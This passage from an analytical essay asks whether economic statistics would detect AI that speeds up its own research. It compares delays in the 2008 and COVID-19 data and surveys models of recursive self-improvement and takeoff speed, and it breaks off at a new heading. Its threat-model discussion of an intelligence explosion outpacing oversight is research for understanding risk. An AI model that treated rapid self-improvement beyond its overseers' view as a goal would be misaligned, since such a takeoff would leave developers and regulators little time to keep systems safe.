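The Department of Labor published the record number of unemployment claims five days after the week ended and 13 days after the US declared a national emergency. The surge was obvious without a statistical test. The four-week average, which smooths out blips, was only 998,250 because three of its four weeks were from before the surge. The department's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020) shows about 6.9 million claims the following week and 6.6 million the week after, for a total of nearly 17 million in three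 weeks.

The other official figures took longer:

| Published in 2020 | Period covered | First figure |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Claims, week ending 21 March | 3,283,000 |
| 3 April | Jobs and unemployment, March | −701,000 jobs, 4.4% |
| 29 April | GDP, January to March | −4.8% |
| 8 May | Jobs and unemployment, April | −20.5 million jobs, 14.7% |
| 8 June | NBER's date for the peak | February 2020 |
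| 30 July | GDP, April to June | −32.9% |

The March 2020 jobs figures were already out of date when William Beach, the head of BLS, presented them in Beach (2020), *Commissioner's Statement on the Employment Situation*. Both surveys ask about the week or pay period that includes the 12th of the month, and BLS (2020) warned that this came before many businesses and schools closed. Even so, Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 701,000 in Preview of Job-Loss Deluge to Come* (2020) reported that the fall was seven times what economists had expected. Citing the weekly claims data, the labor secretary, Eugene Scalia, said in the Department of Labor's *Statement by U.S. Secretary of Labor Scalia on the March Jobs Report* (2020) that the next report would be worse.

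The April 2020 unemployment rate of 14.7% was the highest since the monthly series began in 1948, and it was still too low. Interviewers were supposed to record people whose workplaces had closed because of the pandemic as unemployed on temporary layoff, but they recorded many as employed and absent from work for "other reasons". BLS does not change recorded answers, so it left the official rate alone, but it estimated that correct classification would have added almost five percentage points. The survey's categories didn't suit the millions of people who had a job but no work. AI could create similar problems, for instance if firms kept staff on but gave them much less to do.

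The first-quarter GDP figure covered only about two weeks of widespread closures. The second-quarter figure covered the worst of the recession but did not come out until 30 July. GDP had fallen about 9.5% in the quarter, or 32.9% at an annualised rate.

The NBER committee took only about four months to date the start of the COVID-19 recession, because the downturn was clearly deep. In 2021 it decided that the recession had ended in April 2020, so the recession was already over when the committee announced that it had begun.

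### The Sahm rule and weekly trackers

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a faster way to recognise a recession in 2019, as a trigger for automatic payments to households. The Sahm rule signals that a recession has started when

(average unemployment rate over the latest three months) − (lowest such average in the previous 12 months) ≥ 0.5 percentage points

In early 2008, BLS reported unemployment rates of 4.8%, 5.1% and 5.0% for February, March and April. Their average, 4.97%, was exactly 0.5 points above the previous year's lowest three-month average of 4.47%. The rule would have signaled a recession on 2 May 2008, when the April figure came out, seven months before the NBER's announcement and more than four months before Lehman collapsed.

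The rule was slower than jobless claims in 2020. The three-month average unemployment rate for March was 3.83%, only 0.3 points above its low, because it included two normal months. The rule gave its signal on 8 May, when the average rose to 7.53%, six weeks after the first record jobless claims figure.

Sahm chose the threshold by looking at past recessions, so the rule's record of signalling every recession since 1970 within a few months of its start is partly hindsight. The first real test for false alarms came on 2 August 2024, when July's unemployment rate of 4.3% took the gap to 0.53 points. GDP kept growing and the signal faded within months. Sahm cautioned at the time that the rule might be wrong, because immigration had enlarged the workforce and some of the rise in unemployment came from new arrivals looking for work, not from layoffs. AI would be another unfamiliar cause of rising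 unemployment, and the rule might respond to the rise but would not show that AI was the cause.

Other tools combine weekly or daily data. The Weekly Economic Index, which Daniel Lewis, Karel Mertens and James Stock introduced in spring 2020, extracts the common movement in ten series, including jobless claims, retail sales, steel production, fuel sales, rail traffic and electricity output. It is scaled to annual GDP growth, so a reading of 2 means that GDP would be about 2% higher than a year earlier if the week's conditions lasted a whole quarter. Because the index combines ten series, a blip in one doesn't move it much. But the index relies on the usual relationships holding, and data centres could, for example, push up electricity output without matching growth elsewhere.

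Opportunity Insights, a research group based at Harvard University, built its Economic Tracker from private companies' anonymised records, such as card payments, payrolls and job postings. The economist Raj Chetty and his colleagues used it to show that well-off households had cut spending the most, mainly on in-person services, and that low-paid workers in rich neighbourhoods had lost their jobs as a result. National totals can't show this. The tracker went public in May 2020, after the claims data had already revealed the size of the collapse, so its main contribution was detail. It also depends on companies continuing to share their data, and their customers aren't a random sample of the population.

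### How far the comparison holds for AI

The statistics took months to register the gradual 2008 recession and days or weeks to register the sudden COVID-19 recession. Output and employment figures gave no clear warning of either. The latest GDP figure when Lehman failed showed growth of 3.3%, and employers added an average of 245,000 jobs a month in January and February 2020.

The 2008 crisis is a partial exception. Employment had been falling for months before Lehman collapsed, and the Sahm rule would have signaled in time. But it would have shown that a recession had started, not that a banking panic was coming. Before COVID-19 reached the US economy, the useful warning came from infections, which caused the damage. The counterpart for AI would be a measure of what the systems can do.

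The larger difference between the pandemic and AI is how quickly they affect employment. Governments ordered businesses to close and customers stayed at home, so the pandemic cut payrolls within days. A much better AI system puts nobody out of work in the week its developer finishes it. The pandemic's diffusion time in the timing test was close to zero, which is why fast data were so valuable.

In the earlier illustration, where diffusion took a year, the response was complete in month 31. If weekly data cut the time needed to publish figures and rule out blips to three weeks in total, the change would be clear before the end of month 13 and the response would be complete just before month 25. That is six months earlier, but still too late for a decisive event two years after the capability first exists.

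Even this assumes a large shock. Suppose AI eliminates 5% of US jobs, nearly eight million, and each worker who loses one files a claim and takes six months to find another. The result depends on how long the losses take:

| Time over which the jobs disappear | Extra claims a week | Eventual rise in unemployment | Sahm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | About 150,000 | 2.3 points | Signals in month 3 |
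| Five years | About 30,000 | 0.46 points | No signal |

Ordinary claims were about 232,000 a week just before the pandemic surge. The one-year case would raise them by about two-thirds. The five-year case, with the same total job losses, would raise them by about 13%, which people could easily attribute to a mild slowdown. Unemployment in the five-year case would settle just under the Sahm threshold, because workers would be finding new jobs about as fast as others lost theirs.

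Unemployment insurance claims would miss some effects altogether. A firm that uses AI to avoid hiring lays nobody off, and a graduate who can't find a first job usually doesn't qualify for benefits. The unemployment rate does count that graduate if they are looking for work.

All of these tools are also better at detecting a slump than a boom. The Sahm rule responds only to rising unemployment, and no committee announces the start of a productivity boom. During the pandemic, on 29 October 2020, BEA estimated that GDP had grown 7.4% in the third quarter, an annualised rate of 33.1%. Output would double in four years if it grew at a steady 4.4% a quarter. Economists did not take the figure for a lasting acceleration because they knew that businesses were reopening. If AI began to raise growth during a recovery from some other crisis, economists could attribute the growth to catch-up for years,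 as Kokotajlo suggested.

An AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down payments or power across the country would be much more like COVID-19 than the 2008 crisis. Card spending would collapse the same day, and jobless claims would probably jump within two weeks. By then the attack would already be front-page news.

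## Whether AI-driven AI research would show up in economic data

The 2008 crisis and COVID-19 showed up in the official figures because people lost jobs and bought less. AI that speeds up AI research might have neither effect for some time. It helps some thousands of people at a handful of companies build better AI systems, which the companies may keep for their own use. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how this process could feed on itself and show how it could do so while the rest of the economy grew as usual.

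### The core loop

An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another, with everything else held fixed. If increasing research staff by 1% increases discoveries by 0.5%, the elasticity of discoveries to staff is 0.5.

In the model, algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power that developers need to train a system to a given level. Training a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, now takes about 1/700 as long as it did then. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up the research that produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop, and its strength is the product of the elasticities along it.

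Existing algorithms also affect research speed directly, without any help from AI. Past discoveries can give researchers better tools, or they can use up the easy ideas. With staff and computing power held fixed, progress keeps speeding up if

(elasticity of research speed to algorithms) + (elasticity of capability to algorithms) × (elasticity of research speed to capability) > 1

The threshold is 1 because when algorithms get 1% better, yearly progress must also increase by 1% to keep their growth rate the same. If the three elasticities are 0.4, 1 and 0.5, they sum to 0.9, and the growth rate will have fallen by about 21% by the time algorithms are ten times better. If the last elasticity is 0.7 instead, the sum is 1.1, and the growth rate rises by about 26% over the same tenfold improvement.

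Cunningham and colleagues call the rising case self-sustaining acceleration, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme where capability becomes infinite in finite time. Automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee either, because ideas might get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The elasticities can also fall if AI researchers run short of data, computing power for experiments or people to direct them. Progress could then speed up only for a while.

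### Narrow and broad capabilities

Economic output doesn't appear in the condition. Cunningham and colleagues make this explicit by separating narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output. Only the narrow capabilities feed the loop.

Broad capabilities accelerate only if the sum above is still greater than 1 after adding a term for how the effect of better algorithms on broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve. Suppose the sum is 1.1, but each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency weakens this effect by 0.2%. The added term is then −0.2 and the total is 0.9, so AI research keeps accelerating while AI's usefulness to everyone else grows more and more slowly.

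This could happen because much of AI research, like chess for AlphaZero, can be checked quickly inside a computer, while most work in hospitals or on building sites gives slower, messier feedback and less data to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it mainly in software, mathematics and games. They acknowledge that a clean split between these two kinds of work is a strong simplification. Software has paying customers, so progress there could affect the wider economy, and a narrow system might discover something that makes AI better at everything, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

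An acceleration confined to AI research would barely show up in GDP, partly because GDP counts in-house research at cost. If a company spends $30 billion a year on research and automation doubles the pace of discovery on the same budget, GDP still counts that research as $30 billion a year.

AI companies' use of their own models also involves no sale. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of AI output a day by mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000. A customer buying that much would add to OpenAI's sales, but OpenAI's own use adds only to its costs, such as chips and electricity.

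Even a company's total computing use is a poor guide to its research. In August OpenAI moved work on Astra, its most capable model, into more secure facilities, and within a week the computing power used for Astra-class training experiments fell by a further 59%. Researchers switched to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed.

### The economic loop

More capable AI can also raise output, which pays for the chips and data needed to make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues say this loop can run through a whole economy or through one company's budget. The loop already runs at the company level, because better models bring in revenue and investors. AI companies fund most of their spending with investors' money, so they can buy chips before their customers have gained much from AI.

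Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loop out of their calibration, partly because larger economic loops are slower. The core loop can run whenever a company trains a better model on the chips it already has. The economic loop takes longer because customers have to adopt AI, the money has to arrive and builders have to finish data centres. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

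### How strong the loop is now

To estimate the core loop, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, AI agents and computing power into one quantity, research effort. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each triple every year, so effort has to keep tripling for efficiency to do the same. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score. To sustain itself, the loop would need those 7 points to triple research effort with no extra staff or chips, an increase of about 15% per point.

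They estimate the actual gain from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Studies at that time found no clear gain in engineers' productivity, and one influential study found a loss. By April 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 per point, or about 9%. A gain of 15% per point would have required about a ninefold increase.

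Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and staff time is only part of research effort. The calculation also combines figures from different models, since the staff were using Claude Mythos Preview. But 9% is an average over a period when the gain per point was probably rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It changes a lot with the growth rates one plugs in:

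| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 18% |
| 3 times (the published calibration) | 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 6 times | 25% |

The first four rows use efficiency estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. The tenfold estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, covers every stage of building a model, and with it the estimated 9% is already above the threshold. The last row supposes that research effort now grows faster than before. That is plausible, because OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But better algorithms may work only with more computing power, in which case gains from algorithms alone would run out.

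The calibration therefore can't show which side of the threshold AI research is on. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The same numbers can be used to estimate how fast GDP would grow if the loop ran through the whole economy. At 9% per point, the core loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs. For growth in national output to supply the other 0.4, GDP would have to rise by roughly 6% for every point on the index, or about 4% if the extra money also bought computing power for experiments. Claude's score has risen by at least ten points a year since early 2025, so GDP would be growing by about 50–80% a year. That would be hard to miss, but a loop that ran through research alone, or through a single company's budget,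 could accelerate while GDP stayed on trend.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Almost all the evidence on automated AI research comes from the companies doing it. Anthropic's 26% figure for automated research comes from an index it built from its own records, including Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. The 26% is work at AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large portions of it under close direction, and none is at AL5. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

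OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, while before June agents had worked fewer hours than people. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI warns that research probably won't speed up as much as these measures do.

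Counting agents or their hours exaggerates what they add, because agents can make only some of the possible improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares this to an orchard where a robot picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones. If 40% of the possible improvements are within an agent's reach, running more agents for longer still leaves the other 60% for people. A better model can reach more of them, so progress comes in one-off jumps. In a METR test on speeding up the training of a small language model, the agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding improvements at about $2,500 per 1% improvement.

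In practice the jumps may blur into a smooth rise, because companies release new models often and each human discovery lets agents make new ones. If each generation of agents improved the next by more than the previous generation had improved it, the jumps would grow, as in the self-sustaining case.

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would need to be 5–10 times as strong to sustain itself, compared with about 1.7 times on the 9% estimate. He relies partly on OpenAI's data, in which its models succeeded without help only 86% of the time on research tasks that a person would finish in under 15 minutes. At that rate, a model would complete ten such tasks in a row only about 22% of the time, and automated research would need far longer chains. By contrast, METR's benchmark suggests that Claude Mythos Preview can complete 80% of coding tasks that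 take a person three hours, so benchmarks are a poor guide to success in real research.

Naam admits the comparison isn't like for like. Researchers may also give their agents harder or vaguer tasks than those in a benchmark. An agent that needs one correction in six hours has still saved most of the work, so his data are stronger evidence against fully automated research than against a large speed-up of human research.

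METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, provided more direct evidence of a speed-up in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that computing power for training didn't cause the faster growth. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the increase, or roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

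A doubling of the pace doesn't show whether the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were growing throughout, and a self-sustaining loop would speed up progress without that growth. The doubling does count against one of Naam's arguments, that there was no sign yet of faster progress.

The evidence has serious gaps. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact private information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says the details could help rivals go faster. METR also warns that the benchmark index covers easily verified tasks, so it may overstate real improvement. An acceleration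 limited to such tasks would produce the same index results.

Staff surveys are weaker evidence still. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said of Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual productivity gains don't translate directly into gains for the company. Earlier in the year, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had criticised Anthropic's surveys and asked for larger samples, different framing and more precise answer options.

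Progress only doubled, so if staff really were 12 times as productive, something else must be holding research back, possibly code review. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the people checking the code have become the constraint. This is the weak-links problem within one company. If writing code took 40% of a project's time and became instant, the project would still take 60% as long.

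### Evidence from the rest of the economy

Firms elsewhere report much smaller effects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by the economist Ivan Yotzov and others, in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years.

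Even that would be hard to detect in the statistics. A gain of 1.4% over three years is nearly half a percentage point a year, which would take about 23 years to detect under the earlier formula. Together, the two forecasts imply about 0.6% fewer workers. If that happened across the US, there would be about 945,000 fewer jobs, roughly the size of BLS's error for March 2025.

These are expectations, and executives may have little idea what the next models will do. But the expectations agree with the official figures. Over the past year, US productivity has grown only at its long-run average pace, while Anthropic has made about two years' worth of progress on its benchmarks.

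Coding is the main exception, since outsiders quickly adopted the tools that AI companies use themselves. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 4.5% of all public commits on the code-sharing site GitHub, or about 2.6 million a week. A commit is a saved change to a program, so the number measures activity, not whether people have more useful software or firms earn more from it.

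Some benefits of AI never reach GDP. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much they would need to be paid to give up AI chatbots, and estimated that the value to users is much larger than the companies' revenue. The gap between AI progress and its economic effects is therefore smaller than GDP suggests, but this doesn't help anyone watching GDP for a warning.

### Why the gap exists and what could close it

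Unreleased models explain part of the gap. The progress METR measured depends heavily on three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and had not released. If a company uses a model internally for six months before selling it, six months of warning time are lost before diffusion can start.

The delay also affects public measures of AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi notes that, judging by released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says more generally that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development.

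Either slow diffusion or a narrow acceleration could explain the rest of the gap. If diffusion is the cause, output should pick up as firms adopt existing models, even if AI research slowed down. If AI is improving mainly at research and similar work, output could stay on trend for years while the feedback loop in AI research got stronger. Today's figures fit both explanations. A clear rise in productivity in sectors where results are hard to check, such as medicine or construction, would be evidence against a purely narrow acceleration.

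Some of the risks that Cunningham and colleagues discuss don't depend on output. A small lead over rivals could become a very large one, giving a company or government far more power than anyone else. Developers would have less time to make new systems safe. Laws and regulators would fall further behind, which means a longer response time in the timing test. All of this could follow from a narrow acceleration, so a wider gap between AI progress and economic data is no reason to think the danger is smaller.

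Better data could fill the gap in outsiders' knowledge, even if the economic gap remained. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they split research spending among people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A cheap first step would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would help show whether a shortage of computing power would stop the loop. For the rest of the economy, Cunningham and colleagues want records of which tasks firms use AI for, linked to what those firms produce.

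Companies currently choose most of what they reveal, as noted by Chan and colleagues and in *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI says governments should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI, and Anthropic plans to update its index regularly. One of the most informative numbers so far, the 100-fold rise in computing power for coding agents, came from a product announcement.

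## How long a takeoff would last, compared with the delay in detecting it

If AI research did start to speed itself up, whether economic statistics could give warning in time would depend on how long that process lasted. Several researchers have modeled this, and their estimates range from a few months to many decades. They disagree about how strong the feedback is, but they also measure between different start and end points, so two very different estimates can both be right.

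### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated a median of about three years between AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks people do and AI that could do all of them. In his model, which tracks spending on chips, chip design and software, research speeds up as AI does more of it. He thought the further step to superintelligence would probably take less than a year.

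The model originally put the end point at around 2040, but computing power and algorithms then improved faster than assumed, and newer inputs move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

His takeoff starts when AI could do a fifth of cognitive work, whether or not firms use it for that. If firms had already handed that much work to AI by then, the productivity figures would look unusual. But if handing it over took years, most of the takeoff could happen first.

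### What r measures

Later models mostly start at full automation of AI research and test whether progress would then speed up or fade. That depends on the returns to research effort, r, which Chan and colleagues calculate from two numbers. The first, λ, measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling their number makes progress only about 41% faster, because they duplicate each other's work. The second, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

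When AI does all the research, better software means more research labour. If A is the quality of the software, then

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β), and r = λ/β

where c is a constant. Each time A doubles, the larger automated workforce speeds research up by a factor of 2^λ, and scarcer ideas slow it down by a factor of 2^β. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each takes longer.

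The table shows the effect of small differences in r, assuming that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements alone have recently taken to double training efficiency. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

| r | Second doubling | Thousandfold improvement | Millionfold improvement | Billionfold improvement |
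|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.9 months | 5.4 years | 17 years | 43 years |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 3.8 years | 7.5 years | 11 years |
| 1.1 | 4.2 months | 2.9 years | 4.4 years | 5.2 years |
| 1.2 | 4.0 months | 2.4 years | 3.1 years | 3.3 years |

At 1.1, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about six years. Real software would reach some limit first, but it could improve enormously before then. At 0.9, a billionfold improvement takes most of a working lifetime.

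In the first year, however, the two cases look almost the same, with about 2.8 doublings at 1.1 and 2.5 at 0.9. Even perfect data on AI progress might not show for some time which kind of world we were in. Ord makes a more general version of this point, which is that nobody can tell from returns over a limited period whether a process will eventually explode. (He uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but the dividing line is also at 1.)

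### Ten times the pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues take their values from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research fall between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 8.5 doublings. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

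The takeoff period measured here starts when AI has taken over all AI research, with software still improving at today's speed. It ends at a tenfold speed-up, an arbitrary threshold that may come before or after a decisive event.

The estimate is uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73–2.09, 0.38–2.71 and 1.07–3.21, and two extend well below 1. A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which the standard model rules out. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

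Estimates of r could also be too high, because computing power grew quickly during the period the data cover, and some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have come from more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training run, which would make them too low.

### A faster start

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also start at full automation, but they assume that research speeds up immediately. They imagine a company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Using surveys of AI researchers and a list of specific gains, they estimate that this alone would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, an eightfold jump at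 the start would cut the 17 months to about two.

The simulations vary three things: the size of this initial jump, r (from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2), and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit (between 6 and 16 further tenfold gains in efficiency).

They estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would fit into one year, and about a 40% chance that it would fit into four months. For ten years of progress, the chances are about 20% for one year and 10% for four months. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

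These results imply faster software progress than they appear to, because Davidson and Houlden hold computing power constant and attribute only half of recent progress to software. Three years of overall progress therefore requires six years' worth of software gains.

With such a fast start, the value of r matters within the first year. Under the table's simple assumptions, an eightfold jump followed by an r of 0.9 would give about 2.4 years of overall progress in the first year, and an r of 1 would give 4 years. With an r of 1.1, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine months, so software would reach its limit before the year was over.

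Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their probabilities depend heavily on guesses. For example, they put the chance that r is above 1 at about 60%, which follows directly from spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6 (ln(3.6)/ln(9) = 0.58). If the range had started at 0.2, the chance would have been 44%. They also assume that the company never pauses to check that its systems are safe or legal, or to let people understand what the systems have found. Such pauses could easily be the longest part of a real takeoff.

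### When the coders go first

AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, is faster than most of these simulations. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that it fits six years of progress into eight months, and in their own model the chance of even faster progress is about 20%.

The AI Futures Project's new model, released in December 2025, has a slower median takeoff. Takeoff here runs from the point when AI can replace a company's entire coding staff to superintelligence. The group defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, in virtually all cognitive work. During takeoff, AI has to acquire research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

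Research taste is the main driver of the feedback in this model. In the median case, each doubling of research speed from better taste alone would take 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of simulations the doublings get shorter. Companies also keep adding chips, so AI can reach superintelligence even if the feedback alone would fade.

The model, run with the settings one of its builders prefers, gives a 26% chance that the whole takeoff lasts less than a year and a 43% chance that it lasts less than three. His own forecast is higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip-making and the rest of the economy. He still gives a 40% chance that it lasts more than three years.

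### Running short of computing power

Automated researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Chan and colleagues' calculation ignores this. Davidson and Houlden allow for it with a number α, the percentage by which research effort grows when AI labour grows by 1% and computing power stays the same. Then

r = λα/β

Using Chan and colleagues' averages, r would fall below 1 if α were less than 0.72. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 already includes a reduction for this reason, and an increase because AI researchers would get smarter as well as more numerous.

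They also assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between AI labour and computing power, which means that more labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power to some extent. Suppose the two matter equally at first, and a company gets a thousand times as much AI labour with the same chips. With an elasticity of 1, it gets about 32 times as much research done. With an elasticity of 0.5, it gets only about twice as much, and adding more labour would barely help. Even the eightfold jump at the start would then be impossible.

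Better algorithms alone don't remove the limit that computing power puts on experiments. They reduce the computing power needed for experiments and full-scale training runs by the same proportion, so companies train bigger models and the experiments have to grow too. The limit would matter less if researchers learned to predict large-scale results from small tests, or moved to research that needs less computing power. Millions of automated researchers would have a strong incentive to find such shortcuts, but nobody outside the companies has the data to tell whether they exist.

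Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes a related objection about labour. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. But extra researchers help only if the work can be divided into useful tasks, done at the same time and put back together. Economists have checked these models against technologies that improved by a few per cent a year, which is weak evidence that they would hold for a workforce thousands of times larger. Epoch AI still considers a technological explosion probable after automation.

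### How short a generation can get

The equations above treat progress as continuous, but companies improve AI in steps. Each full turn of the feedback loop, such as designing, training and deploying the next model, takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of turns fit into any period, so progress can't become infinite in finite time no matter how much each turn adds.

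In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers design the chips they run on, and each new generation of chips doubles their speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, and their speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. If no doubling can take less than three months, their speed settles into doubling every three months after three and three-quarter years. It then grows sixteenfold every year but never becomes infinite.

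The same issue affects the 17-month estimate. At ten times today's pace, software would double about every two weeks. The largest training runs now take three months or more, so companies would need to improve software roughly a hundredfold between the start of one run and the start of the next, or rely on changes that don't need a new run, such as training an existing model further. Nobody knows how far that further training can go. Davidson and Houlden's overall conclusion held in a version of their model where companies use some of the gains to shorten training runs.

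Ord finds it plausible that growth in AI capability would speed up until generation times reached their minimum, continue at a steady but much faster rate, and then level off. He doesn't estimate how long any of this would take. Longer generations would make a takeoff last longer, but outsiders would also see fewer new systems. With three-month training runs, a four-month takeoff might involve only one or two new models.

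### An explosion on a knife-edge

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research that starts out only partly automated. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI gets out of a given amount of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks. Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough, and each has its own version of r.

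The central estimate for capability, based on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60–8.22). For efficiency it is 1.07 (0.45–2.52). Both estimates are above 1, but the efficiency estimate is only slightly above it, and 49% of the simulations produce an explosion. The speed of efficiency progress is the biggest unknown, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

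The 49% estimate leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so it is probably too high if those shortages are serious. An explosion with r at 1.07 would start slowly. In the simple calculation behind the table, each doubling would take only about 4% less time than the last, and a millionfold improvement would take about five years, compared with seven and a half years with no acceleration.

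### How long output might take to respond

The estimates so far measure only AI progress. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models the economy. Its model combines the economic loop, in which extra output pays for more chips, with automated research on both software and chips. In a simulation with full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors, growth in the model becomes infinite within six years.

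In the column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues estimate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector, including research, would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8% would be enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times as much effect as automating one in the production of final goods. The 13% figure is low partly because the calculation assumes that tasks only people can do never hold back the rest, whereas in the weak-links model they do. The column also shows that growth could explode despite such bottlenecks if automation spread to new tasks fast enough.

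They also warn that if the feedback is only just strong enough, it may take "many decades" for output to take off. A simplified version with a single equation shows why. Suppose growth starts at 3% a year, and feedback from output would make it infinite after T years. Then

growth after t years = 3% / (1 − t/T)

The growth rate doubles after half of T and reaches ten times its starting value after nine-tenths of T. If T is 6 years, growth reaches 6% after three years and 30% after about five and a half. If T is 60 years, growth is only about 3.3% after five years, too close to the starting 3% to tell apart in official figures. An economy can therefore be on an explosive path for decades while its statistics look normal.

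Output would probably respond even later than the single equation suggests, because the economic loop is slower than the one through software.

### Running the timing test

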